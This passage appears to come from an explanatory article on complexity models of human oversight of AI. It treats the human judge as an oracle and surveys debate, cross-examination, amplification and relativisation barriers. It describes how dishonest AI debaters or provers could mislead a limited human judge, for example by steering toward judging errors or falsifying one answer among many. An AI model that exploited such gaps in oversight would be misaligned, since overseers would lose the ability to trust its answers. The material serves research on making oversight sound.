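# Human Judgement as an Oracle: Complexity Models of How People Check Machine Answers

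## What it means to treat a human judge as an oracle

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that answers questions of a fixed kind, each in one step. Theorists who study the supervision of AI systems use oracles to model a human judge. When a computation needs an opinion, such as whether a paragraph is misleading or a study is flawed, it queries the oracle, which returns the answer a human judge would have given. The theorists then ask which problems the judge can settle with help from powerful but untrusted machines, and how many human judgements this takes.

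Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, motivate the model with the example of an AI system that drafts a law or a legal contract. Whether a clause is sound depends on how people, and in the worst case a court, interpret its words. The paper cites losses of millions of dollars from misplaced commas, so whoever trains the system wants to know that every clause is right. Suppose a contract has 2,000 clauses and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each. Checking one draft then takes about 333 hours and gives the trainer one label, good or bad, for one training example. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the same example for the same reason.

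### Problems, machines and running time

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a certain type, such as "is this number prime?" or "is every clause of this contract sound?". Theorists write each input as a string of zeros and ones and identify the problem with the set of strings for which the correct answer is yes. They call this set a language, usually $L$, and its members yes-instances. Deciding $L$ means correctly determining, for every string $x$, whether $x$ belongs to $L$.

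The restriction to yes or no is less limiting than it seems. To produce a contract, one can ask whether a good contract exists that begins with the letter A, then with B, and so on, and build the text letter by letter from the answers.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that fixes each next move. It can carry out any algorithm, so proofs use it as a stand-in for "program". Its running time is the number of steps it takes, measured against the length $n$ of the input. A machine runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For an input of length 100, $n^2$ is 10,000, while the exponential $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. Theorists treat polynomial time as a rough equivalent of "feasible", although $n^{100}$ is also polynomial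 and is far too slow in practice.

The following classes of problems come up throughout the subject:

- **P** contains the problems that a machine can decide in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems where every yes-instance has a short solution, called a witness, that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Working out who wins a board game with a limited number of moves is a typical case.

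*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE, each of which contains the one before it, to describe how far human supervision might reach. It replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that takes a statement and returns true or false. If $H$ answers questions unaided, it can handle the problems in P. If an AI system proposes an answer and $H$ only checks it, supervision extends to the problems in NP, and if two AI systems argue against each other, it extends to those in PSPACE.

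That analogy treats the person as an ordinary program. This links it directly to the textbook complexity classes, but it fits the contract poorly, because nobody has a program that recognises a sound clause.

### A machine that can put questions to a person

An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can send queries to an oracle and use the answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes a machine with one additional tape for queries and another for answers. To use the oracle, the machine writes its query $z$ on the query tape and enters a special state. The oracle's answer appears on the answer tape in the next step, and the computation continues. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define the oracle as a function $O$ from strings of some length $l$ to a single bit. The notation $M^O(x)$ means the output of machine $M$ on input $x$ when $O$ answers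 its queries.

For the contract, $M$ is a page of instructions in plain English: *Go through the clauses in order. For each one, show the judge the clause with the definitions and cross-references it relies on, and ask whether it is sound. If any answer is no, output 0. Otherwise output 1.* Running $M$ on the 2,000-clause draft takes up to 2,000 queries. Treating $M$ as natural-language instructions is standard in the literature. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) both do so.

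Treating the judge as a function is a strong idealisation. A function has no memory, so it always gives the same answer to the same question. (A later refinement, the stochastic oracle, replaces the fixed answer with a fresh random draw.) A function also has no information about the case beyond what the query contains. If clause 40 is harmless on its own but ruinous in combination with clause 900, the judge will answer "sound" to a query that shows only clause 40. The fault then lies with the instructions in $M$, which failed to put the two clauses in the same query.

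An oracle query counts as one step, so a lawyer spending ten minutes on a clause adds as much to the running time as a processor flipping a bit. Running time is therefore a poor measure of human effort, since a computation of $T$ steps might contain almost no queries or close to $T$ of them. Theorists count queries separately from time for this reason.

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed an earlier complexity model "that includes a human in the process", though they aimed to classify the problems that AI researchers regard as hard. In the newer work, the oracle need not be a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let it cover search results, readings from a camera or sensor, and the output of other software. Chen and colleagues add a large database such as the web, and Chiesa and colleagues add a physician's opinion and a laboratory test on a candidate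 drug. Checking a contract could well require both a lawyer's view on whether a clause is too vague and a database lookup on whether the statute it cites is still in force. The same mathematics applies to all of these sources, because one can ask for the answer but cannot derive it from a formula.

### Why the judge is a black box

Classical results on proofs between a strong party and a weak one show how little the weak party needs to check. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that these results apply to tasks with mathematically precise definitions, where everyone can read the code that defines a correct answer. Nobody can write code that decides when "reasonable efforts" is too loose a promise, so the only way to find out is to show a lawyer the clause and ask.

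We can treat a human judge as an oracle even if the brain is a kind of computer, as it may well be. We model the judge as a black box because we don't know the program, which rules out any proof method that has to examine how the program works.

A model trained to predict the lawyers' verdicts has code that can be read, but a proof about that code applies to the model, not to the lawyers. Irving and colleagues proposed such predictors to save human time. The predictors learn from a limited number of human answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect an oracle obtained this way to be flawed. If the training data contained no examples of a certain type of indemnity clause, a correct proof that the predictor would approve the contract is little evidence of what a lawyer would do.

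A theorem that holds for every black-box oracle applies equally to a cautious lawyer, a careless one, and judges whose habits nobody has studied. But a black-box protocol cannot exploit any regularity in human judgement, not even the likelihood that a lawyer who accepts a clause will accept a close paraphrase of it. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries for an important family of problems. The bound applies only to protocols with black-box access, and they conclude that further progress requires giving up that assumption. They also write that all earlier theory of debate has modelled human judgement as a black-box oracle. This fits the work since 2023 but is a little loose for the 2018 paper, where the judge is formally an algorithm.

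The oracle also defines what is correct, because the yes-instances are whatever $M$ accepts when $O$ answers. If every lawyer would overlook a certain trap in clause 212, then a contract with that trap counts as good in this model. The theorems can guarantee that a quick check agrees with an exhaustive human review, but not that the exhaustive review would be right.

### Judges and provers

The check involves a prover and a judge. A prover is powerful but untrusted, and argues for an answer. The judge, which most of the papers call the "verifier", is weak but trusted, and decides the outcome. In the contract example, the prover is the AI system that wrote the draft and claims that every clause is sound. The judge is a simple procedure that can ask a lawyer a few questions. Some protocols have one prover, while others have two, called debaters, one of whom defends the draft while the other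 attacks it.

A protocol is a fixed set of rules for this exchange, and a good one has two properties. Completeness means that when the claim is true and a prover argues for it honestly, the judge accepts with high probability. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the judge rejects with high probability whatever a dishonest prover does. A protocol needs both, because a judge could achieve perfect completeness by accepting every claim or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim.

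For debates, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put numbers on this. Call the debaters A, who argues that $x$ is in $L$, and B, who argues that it is not. A protocol has completeness $c$ and soundness $s$, with $1 \ge c > \frac{1}{2} > s \ge 0$, if:

- when $x$ is in $L$ and A is honest, the judge accepts with probability at least $c$, against every possible opponent B′;
- when $x$ is not in $L$ and B is honest, the judge accepts with probability at most $s$, against every possible opponent A′.

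Smaller values of $s$ are better. The dishonest side may use unlimited computation, while the honest side must work within a fixed time limit. This requirement is deliberately demanding. Irving and colleagues had based the case for debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and the definition makes it possible to prove or disprove that claim for a given protocol.

The gap between $c$ and $s$ can be modest. If a judge gets the right result with probability $\frac{2}{3}$, running the whole protocol 101 times with fresh randomness and taking the majority verdict gives the wrong result less than half a percent of the time. This works only if the runs are independent.

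The guarantee also doesn't cover a debate in which both sides are dishonest. It assumes that A is honest when the claim is true and that B is honest when it is false, so somebody competent has to be arguing for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that one can count on this in practice, so they look for protocols with one prover.

### Solutions that human judgement could confirm

So far we had a draft and asked whether it was sound. Usually the client has only a brief, which lists what the contract should achieve. Let $x$ be the brief. The question is now whether any contract meets it and has only sound clauses. Searching for one directly is hopeless, because even two possible wordings for each of 2,000 clauses give $2^{2000}$ drafts. But if somebody provides a finished draft $w$, the lawyers can check it clause by clause.

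This is NP with a person as the oracle. A language $L$ is in $NP^O$ if there is a polynomial-time oracle machine $M$ such that $x$ is in $L$ exactly when some witness $w$, of length polynomial in the length of $x$, satisfies $M^O(x, w) = 1$. In the example, $M$ queries the oracle about every clause, then about whether the draft achieves each item in the brief. The number of judgements may be very large, but it is polynomial, so an organisation with enough time and lawyers could in principle make them all.

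$MA^O$ is the version with randomness. The letters stand for Merlin, the wizard who supplies the witness, and Arthur, the king who tosses coins and checks it. The machine $M$ is now probabilistic, and the exact condition becomes a gap:

- if $x$ is in $L$, there is some witness $w$ that $M^O$ accepts with probability greater than $\frac{2}{3}$;
- if $x$ is not in $L$, then $M^O$ accepts *every* witness $w$ with probability less than $\frac{1}{3}$.

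Suppose the clauses of a contract may contradict each other. A contract of 2,000 clauses has 1,999,000 pairs, and the machine might ask the oracle about 200 random pairs instead of all of them. If the brief is achievable, some draft has no contradictions, and that draft always passes. Suppose instead that in every possible draft for the brief, at least 1 per cent of the pairs clash. The chance that 200 random pairs miss all the clashes is then at most $0.99^{200}$, about 13 per cent, which is below $\frac{1}{3}$. If a bad draft could have just one clashing pair, though, the sample would almost always miss it. The gap would be gone, and this machine would not decide the problem. The definition of $MA^O$ also covers randomness that comes from the oracle, because lawyers asked the same question do not always agree.

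Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the problems in $NP^O$ and $MA^O$ arguably the most important for safety. In these problems, an AI system proposes a plan and gives a long argument that the plan will do what people want, which people could in principle check step by step. If the system cannot lay out how it reached a good plan as a polynomially long series of steps that humans can judge, the problem lies outside these classes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this case among their open questions.

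### Real answers and predicted answers

In the formal model, both debaters and the judge have the same access to $O$. Taken literally, this would defeat the purpose, because a debater preparing an argument about the contract may need the oracle's answers on all 2,000 clauses, and sending each of those queries to a lawyer would save nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret queries to $O$ differently depending on who makes them. A human rater answers the judge's queries during training, but when a debater queries $O$, the AI system predicts what the rater would say, using knowledge from its original training or earlier debates. These predictions take no human time, but they do take computing time, which the model counts as part of the debater's running time. The number of human answers needed for training therefore equals the number of queries the judge makes. If the judge can settle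 each contract with five queries, training on a thousand drafts takes 5,000 human answers, while a full review of every clause would take two million.

After training, when the system works for actual clients, the debate continues without human answers. The user accepts A's output unless B points out a flaw.

The weak point in this reading is its assumption that AI systems predict raters perfectly, since the proofs give the debaters the true $O$. The authors concede that this "may attribute too much power to these systems", and they ask whether an approximately correct oracle $O'$ would be enough for the debaters. Without a proof that it would be, the completeness guarantee does not cover an honest debater who wrongly expects the lawyers to approve clause 212, and that debater may lose a debate about a good contract.

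## Which problems a judge can decide with help

A single checked answer reaches only NP, while a full debate reaches PSPACE. There is a series of classes between the two, and each extra statement moves the debate up one class. Irving and colleagues illustrate the first steps with a choice of holiday destination. If A answers "Alaska", the judge cannot tell whether a better destination exists, so B names a rival. A judge who can rank any two destinations will then pick the best one, because B can beat any other answer. But if B names Bali because it sounds warmer, A may know that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and B may know of an express passport service. The debate therefore continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier.

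Logicians write $\exists x$ for "there is an $x$" and $\forall y$ for "for every $y$". A wants the judge to say yes and chooses the $\exists$ statements. B wants a no and chooses the $\forall$ statements. Let $H(q, x, y, \ldots)$ equal 1 if the judge, having read the question $q$ and the statements, decides for A. Irving and colleagues match each length of debate with a class and with a way of training AI systems:

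| Statements | What the debate settles | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | supervised learning (copying human answers) |
| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | reinforcement learning (seeking human approval) |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P | two-round games |
| $n$, fixed | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | $\Sigma_n$P | $n$-round games |
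| polynomial in the length of $q$ | the same, with a growing number of moves | PSPACE | games of variable length |

The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy. Most theorists expect each step to add new problems, but nobody has proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P.

### A small formula played as a debate

Take statements that are single bits, and a judge who checks three conditions:

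$$\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z:\ (x \lor y) \land (y \lor z) \land (\lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

The first condition requires at least one of $x$ and $y$ to be 1. The other two together require $z$ to differ from $y$.

A opens with $x = 1$, which meets the first condition whatever the later moves are. B replies $y = 0$, A answers $z = 1$, and the judge substitutes the three values and finds every condition met. If B had chosen $y = 1$, A would have answered $z = 0$ and also won, so the formula is true. A can still lose by opening with $x = 0$, because B can then play $y = 0$, and the first condition fails whatever A does next.

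The order of moves matters because if A had to choose $z$ before B chose $y$, B would copy $z$ and win. A's winning strategy is therefore a plan with a reply to everything B might do. Here the plan has two replies, but if B makes 100 such choices, it may need $2^{100}$, too many for any judge to read as a witness. A debate follows only one branch of the plan, which B's choices determine.

### Why polynomially many statements reach PSPACE

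Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which optimal play in a polynomially long debate solves the problem. Their proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook theorem, and the idea behind that theorem is also a kind of debate. The theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a formula with alternating $\exists$ and $\forall$ moves.

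Let $M$ be a machine that solves the problem using $S$ cells of memory, where $S$ is polynomial in the length of the input. A snapshot of $M$ records the contents of its memory, the position of its head and its current state. $M$ has at most $2^m$ different snapshots, for some $m$ roughly proportional to $S$. If $M$ runs for more than $2^m$ steps, it must repeat a snapshot, and then it loops forever. So if $M$ accepts the input, it does so within $2^m$ steps.

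A claims that $M$ gets from its starting snapshot to an accepting one in $2^m$ steps (a machine that finishes early just stays where it is). The debate then runs as follows:

1. A states the snapshot halfway through the computation.
2. B chooses which half to dispute.
3. They repeat this on the disputed half, which covers half as many steps.
4. After $m$ rounds the dispute concerns a single step, and the judge checks it against the rules of $M$.

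If the original claim is true, A can state the real midpoint each time, and both halves are true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint A states, since two true halves would make the whole claim true. B picks a false half every time, so the judge ends up checking an impossible step. Each round has one $\exists$ move and one $\forall$ move, so the debate has the form of the quantified formula. A computation of $2^{100}$ steps takes 100 rounds.

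Debates of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE, because a machine can work out who wins under perfect play by going through the possible debates one at a time. It needs to store only the current debate and which alternatives it has already tried, and this takes polynomial memory. Together the two directions show that DEBATE = PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues apply the same halving to counting primes. Suppose A claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. A must also say how many lie below 50 and how many from 50 upwards. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of A's figures must be wrong. If A says 15 and 11, B disputes the upper range and A must split it again. After at most seven splits, A has made a false claim about a single number, and the judge only needs to test whether that number is prime. The best known algorithm takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps to count the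 primes of up to $n$ bits, while the debate takes about $n$ rounds.

### Cross-examination and records too long to read

NEXP is the class of problems whose yes-instances have a witness that a machine can check in exponential time, though the witness may be exponentially long. An ordinary debate works poorly with such a witness because A cannot state all of it, so A can make up each part when B asks about it.

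Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, reported work at OpenAI on how people can get correct answers from experts in unfamiliar fields. A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous term and decide what it means only after hearing the objection. Their remedy, cross-examination, asks a separate copy of the debater, which has not heard the objection, what the term means. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit this idea with extending debate's power to all of NEXP.

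Four regions that all border one another cannot be coloured with three colours so that neighbours always differ. Suppose A claims to have such a colouring but doesn't write it down. If B disputes the border between regions 1 and 2, A can answer "red and blue". A can also name two different colours for any other border B disputes instead, so no single challenge exposes the lie.

Now suppose the judge can question separate copies of A, asking each about one region without telling it which border is in dispute. The copies start from the same state, with any random choices fixed in advance, so each answer depends only on the region. There are four regions and only three colours, so two of the fixed answers must be the same. B works out which two and names that border. The judge asks one copy about each of the two regions and gets the same colour twice.

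With four regions, A could just write the colouring down. But suppose each region has a 100-bit name, a short program decides which regions share a border, and any two regions may share one. A colouring then has $2^{100}$ entries, and deciding whether a valid one exists is, in general, as hard as any problem in NEXP. The debate works the same way, and the judge still reads only two colours. If a valid colouring exists, A answers from it and none of B's challenges succeeds. If none exists, the copies' fixed answers must contain a clash, which B can find.

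The method works only if the copies cannot share answers. If the copy questioned about region 2 has access to the answer "red" for region 1, it can choose another colour, and A can again invent answers. By the early 1990s, complexity theorists had proved that a judge who questions two cooperating provers in separate rooms can decide exactly the problems in NEXP. In that setting the judge has to find inconsistencies by asking clever random questions, whereas in a debate B looks for them.

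### Earlier games between opposing provers

Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and colleagues (1995) studied debate between two untrusted provers well before 2018. In their model, two candidates debate before a busy voter who catches only a few bits of what they say and tosses a small number of coins. They proved that such a voter can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

In a related model, the refereed game, the judge may question each prover in private. If the judge hides nothing from the provers, these games also decide PSPACE, according to the complexity class catalogue *Class Description*. With private questions they decide EXP, the problems that a machine can solve in exponential time. Gutoski and Watrous, in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, credit Feige and Kilian with proving that refereed games can decide every problem in EXP. Feige and Kilian's 1997 work relies on arithmetisation,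 which replaces the logical steps of a computation with polynomial equations so that the judge can test a huge claim at a few random points. They also used algebraic methods to settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a single prover was known to need. Such methods require access to the computation's individual steps, which is a problem when one of those steps is a human opinion.

EXP contains PSPACE and lies inside NEXP. Cross-examination is more powerful because the debater has no memory. A prover in a refereed game remembers every question it has answered and can adjust its later answers accordingly, while a fresh copy of the debater sees only the current question.

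### Comparing debate with other training schemes

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same measure to other proposals for training AI systems with human feedback, again modelling the person as a polynomial-time algorithm. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which any optimally trained model answers correctly. Training a model to imitate human answers accesses P, debate accesses PSPACE, and debate with cross-examination accesses NEXP.

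In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. In the limit, this resembles a person who can delegate questions to copies of themselves, who can delegate further questions. Hubinger first placed this scheme at PSPACE. In his proof, the person receives a snapshot of a computation, carries out one step and passes on the new snapshot. The whole snapshot has to fit into a question, so the computation can use only polynomial memory.

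His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised this to EXP by having the person ask instead what cell $i$ contained at step $j$. The answer depends on a few similar questions about step $j-1$, and so on back to the start. The numbers $i$ and $j$ may be exponentially large, but their digits fit on a page, so nobody has to write out the full memory.

Hubinger also considered market making, where one model predicts what the person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. He placed it at EXP. If the person can also follow pointers to texts of any length and trust that nobody has tampered with them, both market making and amplification reach every problem that a machine can solve, however long it takes.

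These results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place on the list. Amplification moved from PSPACE to EXP because somebody thought of better questions, not because the scheme changed. The list is therefore weak evidence that one proposal is better than another.

### Counting the human's share of the work

None of these classes measures how much work the person must do. Shahaf and Amir addressed this in 2007 with the human-assisted Turing machine, which counts human and machine effort separately. Suppose a firm wants to rank 1,000 contract clauses by risk, and a lawyer can say which of any two is riskier. Comparing every pair takes 499,500 judgements. A standard sorting method needs fewer than 9,000, because the computer chooses each comparison based on earlier answers.

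Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* describes several versions of the human in Shahaf and Amir's model. In the simplest, the person decides certain kinds of question in constant time. In a second, the time grows with the length of the question. In a third, the person answers correctly only with probability $p$, and in a fourth, the person performs better for a reward. The third version assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the person, whereas in the debate models the oracle's answers define what is correct.

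In Shahaf and Amir's model, the human works alongside the computer, and no untrusted prover tries to mislead either of them. The same is true of the Human Oracle Model, which Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) used in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* to compare existing systems that combine human and machine work. These models help count human effort, but they don't show how a person could check an answer from a system they don't trust.

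### How far the analogy goes

The results for debate assume a judge who never errs. In the small formula above, suppose the judge gets one of the eight endings wrong and rules for B after $x = 1$, $y = 0$, $z = 1$. B can now win by answering $x = 1$ with $y = 0$, and A still loses by opening with $x = 0$, so B can always win even though the formula is true. The number of endings grows exponentially with the length of the debate, and a strong dishonest debater will steer towards any that the judge gets wrong.

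The debaters also need unlimited computing power and perfect play. A single debate is good evidence for A's answer only if B would have found any flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that assuming unbounded debaters leaves it unclear whether real models could follow the honest strategy, or whether limits on computation would favour the dishonest debater. Irving and colleagues take some confidence from AlphaZero, which reached a superhuman level at Go by playing against itself, with the rules of the game deciding who won. Nobody has shown that AlphaZero plays perfectly, so its success suggests that imperfect players can still do well. But the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, whereas a human judging contracts can make mistakes.

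Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, the models and their training, rather than the human feedback, limit what AI systems can learn from debate.

A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that even this may be of little use for safety. Real machines presumably cannot solve problems outside P, so if PSPACE is larger than P, nobody can build the perfect debaters that the proofs describe, and the proofs don't cover the debaters people actually train. Another commenter agreed that trained models will fall short of the optimum, but replied that it's still useful to know what would happen at the optimum. He said he likewise trusts a reinforcement learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

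The theorem does not guarantee that a trained system will give correct answers, but it does rule out one serious defect in the rules of debate. For problems in PSPACE, with a judge who follows the instructions correctly, a false answer cannot win against a perfect opponent. If it could, better training would only make debaters better at defending false answers.

The second commenter also doubted that P describes what people can do. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, while people have fixed limits. He could not multiply a trillion numbers together, a problem in P, but he could solve any logical satisfiability puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, even though the general problem is among the hardest in NP.

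## Why a proof system must survive an unknown oracle

If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, everyone can read its code, but an oracle has no code to read. As a result, two of the most famous theorems in complexity theory no longer hold in general when the judge is an oracle.

One of them concerns IP (interactive proofs), the class of problems that a single untrusted prover can settle in conversation with a polynomial-time judge who tosses coins. Completeness must be above $\frac{2}{3}$ and soundness below $\frac{1}{3}$. Shamir proved in 1992 that IP = PSPACE, so a single prover can settle everything that a debate can. The other is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. It shows that a prover can encode a witness for a problem in NP so that a judge who reads just three randomly chosen bits of the encoding has a real chance of noticing a false claim.

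Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that both of these theorems are false once the computation can consult a black box. If the theorems held for human judges, there would be much less need for a second AI system to argue against the first.

### What it means to relativise

Let $C$ and $D$ be two complexity classes, each defined by a type of machine or protocol. For an oracle $O$, the class $C^O$ contains the problems that the same type of machine or protocol can decide when every party can query $O$. The statement $C = D$ relativises if $C^O = D^O$ for every oracle $O$.

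The proof that PSPACE contains NP is a simple example. A machine with polynomial memory can try every possible witness in turn and run the checker on each, reusing the same memory. If the checker sends queries to an oracle, the machine forwards them and continues as before, so the argument does not depend on how the oracle arrives at its answers.

Two equal classes can become unequal when both get the same oracle. Fortnow explains in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that it is a misnomer to speak of relativising a class. A class is just a set of problems, and only the machines that solve them can query an oracle. Two types of machine that solve the same problems unaided can differ in how much use they make of it. A machine with polynomial memory has time for exponentially many queries, while the judge in an interactive proof does not.

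Here, $PSPACE^O$ allows only queries of polynomial length, because no person could read an exponentially long one. A PSPACE machine can write such queries if its query tape doesn't count towards its memory.

Theorists first used relativisation to find out which proof techniques could not work. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different, so no relativising proof can settle whether P = NP. In 1994 Fortnow found that, of the hundreds of results since the 1975 paper, only some about interactive proofs failed to relativise.

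### Where the proofs need the code

Suppose a client is considering adding a liability cap and an arbitration clause to a contract. Let $x = 1$ if the draft includes the cap and $y = 1$ if it includes the clause. The lawyer accepts any draft with at least one of the two, so three of the four possible drafts are acceptable. A single prover claims that all four are acceptable.

If everyone knows the lawyer's rule, the judge can turn it into arithmetic. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes

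$$p(x,y) = 1-(1-x)(1-y) = x+y-xy.$$

This polynomial agrees with the rule when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, but it also has a value at, say, $x = 5$. The judge does all arithmetic modulo a prime such as 101, which leaves 101 numbers to choose from, and proceeds as follows:

1. The judge asks for the function $g(x) = p(x,0) + p(x,1)$. It must be a straight line, because $p$ contains no powers of $x$, and $g(0)+g(1)$ must equal the claimed total. The true function is $x+1$, which gives 3.
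2. To defend a total of 4, the prover has to send a different line, such as $2x+1$.
3. The judge picks a random number for $x$, say 5. The prover's line gives 11.
4. The judge works out $p(5,0)+p(5,1) = 5+1 = 6$ and rejects the claim.

Two different lines agree at no more than one point, so the judge misses the lie with probability at most $\frac{1}{101}$. With 100 options instead of two, the prover and the judge handle one variable per round, and at the end the judge needs the value of $p$ at a single random point. Shamir's proof handles $\exists$ and $\forall$ with similar algebra.

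Now suppose nobody knows the rule, and the only way to learn the lawyer's opinion of a draft is to ask. The lawyer can judge a draft with a cap or without one, but $x = 5$ does not describe any draft. The judge could reconstruct $p$ from the lawyer's answers on all four drafts, but with 100 yes-or-no options instead of two, this would take $2^{100}$ queries.

The PCP theorem also relies on algebraic encodings. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani argued instead that these theorems don't relativise because of local checkability, which means that one can check an ordinary computation by looking at a few symbols at a time. Fortnow disagrees, because he finds that local checkability survives an oracle if the machines have reasonable access to it. He blames the algebra, and as evidence he proves that IP = PSPACE holds relative to certain algebraic extensions of oracles. Such an oracle also gives consistent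 answers at points like $x = 5$, which a human judge cannot do.

### One falsified judgement in a thousand

To show that every method fails, and not just one, we can use a computation that asks the oracle 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no questions and outputs the parity of the answers (whether the number of yeses is odd or even). A lone prover hands over a list of the answers with one falsified, which makes the output wrong. A judge who checks ten answers at random finds the false one with probability $\frac{10}{1000}$, or 1 per cent. The judge needs 667 queries to find it two times out of three.

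A lone judge who makes few queries can still be fooled, however clever the conversation with the prover. If the judge makes ten queries, at least one of the 1,000 questions has no more than a 1 per cent chance of being asked. Suppose the judge accepts a true claim with probability $\frac{2}{3}$. If the oracle's answer to that one question were changed, the claim would be false, but the prover could behave exactly as before, and the judge could notice the change only by asking that question. The judge would therefore still accept with a probability of about 66 per cent. To bring this below $\frac{1}{3}$, every question must have more than a $\frac{1}{3}$ chance of being asked, which takes over 333 queries on average.

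With an opposing debater, one query is enough. A lists the 1,000 answers, B points to a false one, and the judge asks the oracle that question. If A's list is correct, the oracle will confirm any answer B disputes. A computer can add up the list, so the addition takes no human time.

Random checks are as likely to miss one unsound clause in a long contract as one changed answer in a parity calculation, even though nobody judges contracts by parity. Changing one answer changes the verdict on a contract only when all the other clauses are sound, whereas it always changes the parity, but a dishonest prover can deliberately choose a contract with only one unsound clause.

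### Oracles that defeat a single prover

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) proves a general version of the parity argument. The oracle $A$ fixes its answer to each question with one independent toss of a fair coin. The problem is to decide, for each length $n$, whether $A$ answers yes to an odd number of $n$-bit strings. A machine with polynomial memory can ask all $2^n$ questions one by one and track the parity in a single bit, but a polynomial-time judge can ask only a tiny fraction of them.

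The proof pairs up oracles that differ in a single answer that the judge is unlikely to ask for. The parities differ, but the judge can hardly tell the two oracles apart, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. Once $n$ is large enough, any given judge is wrong for more than a third of all oracles. A valid proof system has to be right at every length, so the chance that it works for a random oracle shrinks towards zero as more lengths are considered. There are only countably many programs the judge could follow, so with probability one none of them works. Therefore $IP^A$ is strictly smaller than $PSPACE^A$ for almost all oracles $A$.

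Chang and colleagues also prove a stronger result that is closer to AI supervision. It concerns co-NP, the class of problems in which every *no*-instance has a short witness. "This plan has no flaw" is a typical co-NP claim because a single flaw refutes it.

Their example divides some of the oracle's questions into blocks. For $n = 40$ there are about a million blocks of 20 questions each, and the claim is that no block has only yes answers. If the claim is false, an opponent can name an all-yes block and the judge can confirm it with 20 queries. If it is true, a lone prover has no short proof to offer. For almost all oracles, no interactive proof can decide claims of this form at every length.

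The results extend to several cooperating provers whom the judge questions separately, so adding a second prover is not enough by itself. The second prover helps in the parity example because it has a reason to expose the first one's lie.

How reliable the judge must be matters a great deal. Chang and colleagues define a class called IPP, which does equal PSPACE for every oracle. In IPP, the judge only has to accept true claims with probability above one half and false claims with probability below one half, by any margin. Checking one random answer out of $2^{100}$ provides such a margin, but it is too small for any feasible number of repetitions to produce a reliable verdict.

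For the PCP theorem, Fortnow builds an oracle $A$ step by step to defeat each possible judge. He proves that no fixed power of $n$ bounds the number of proof bits needed for all the problems in $NP^A$. In the problems he uses, the judge must decide whether $A$ answers yes to any string of a certain length. Suppose the string has 100 bits, and the judge can run for 1,000 steps and read ten bits of the proof. Ten bits have 1,024 possible values, and the judge can make at most 1,000 queries for each, so for any given coin tosses it could ask about only about a million of the $2^{100}$ possible strings. Fortnow makes the oracle answer yes to a string that the judge will almost never ask about.

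This argument depends on queries longer than the part of the proof the judge may read. A sceptic could reply that a lawyer obviously can't assess a clause without reading all of it. The parity example doesn't have this weakness, because its queries can be short and the judge can know them all in advance.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, extend the barrier to cryptography. ROM stands for random oracle model, in which cryptographers replace a scrambling program called a hash function with a random function that everyone can query. A succinct argument is a short proof that a long computation is correct, and it only has to be sound against provers with limited resources. Barbara and colleagues prove that no succinct argument in this model works for computations that query the random oracle.

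Chen and colleagues explain the result with the same intuition as the parity example. If a computation makes many queries to a random oracle and its output depends on every answer, the judge has to check them all. Limiting the prover's resources doesn't help, because falsifying one answer out of 1,000 takes hardly any computing power. The theorem rules out a proof system that covers all computations, but not one that covers only computations whose output stays the same when a few answers are wrong.

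### Why debate keeps its power

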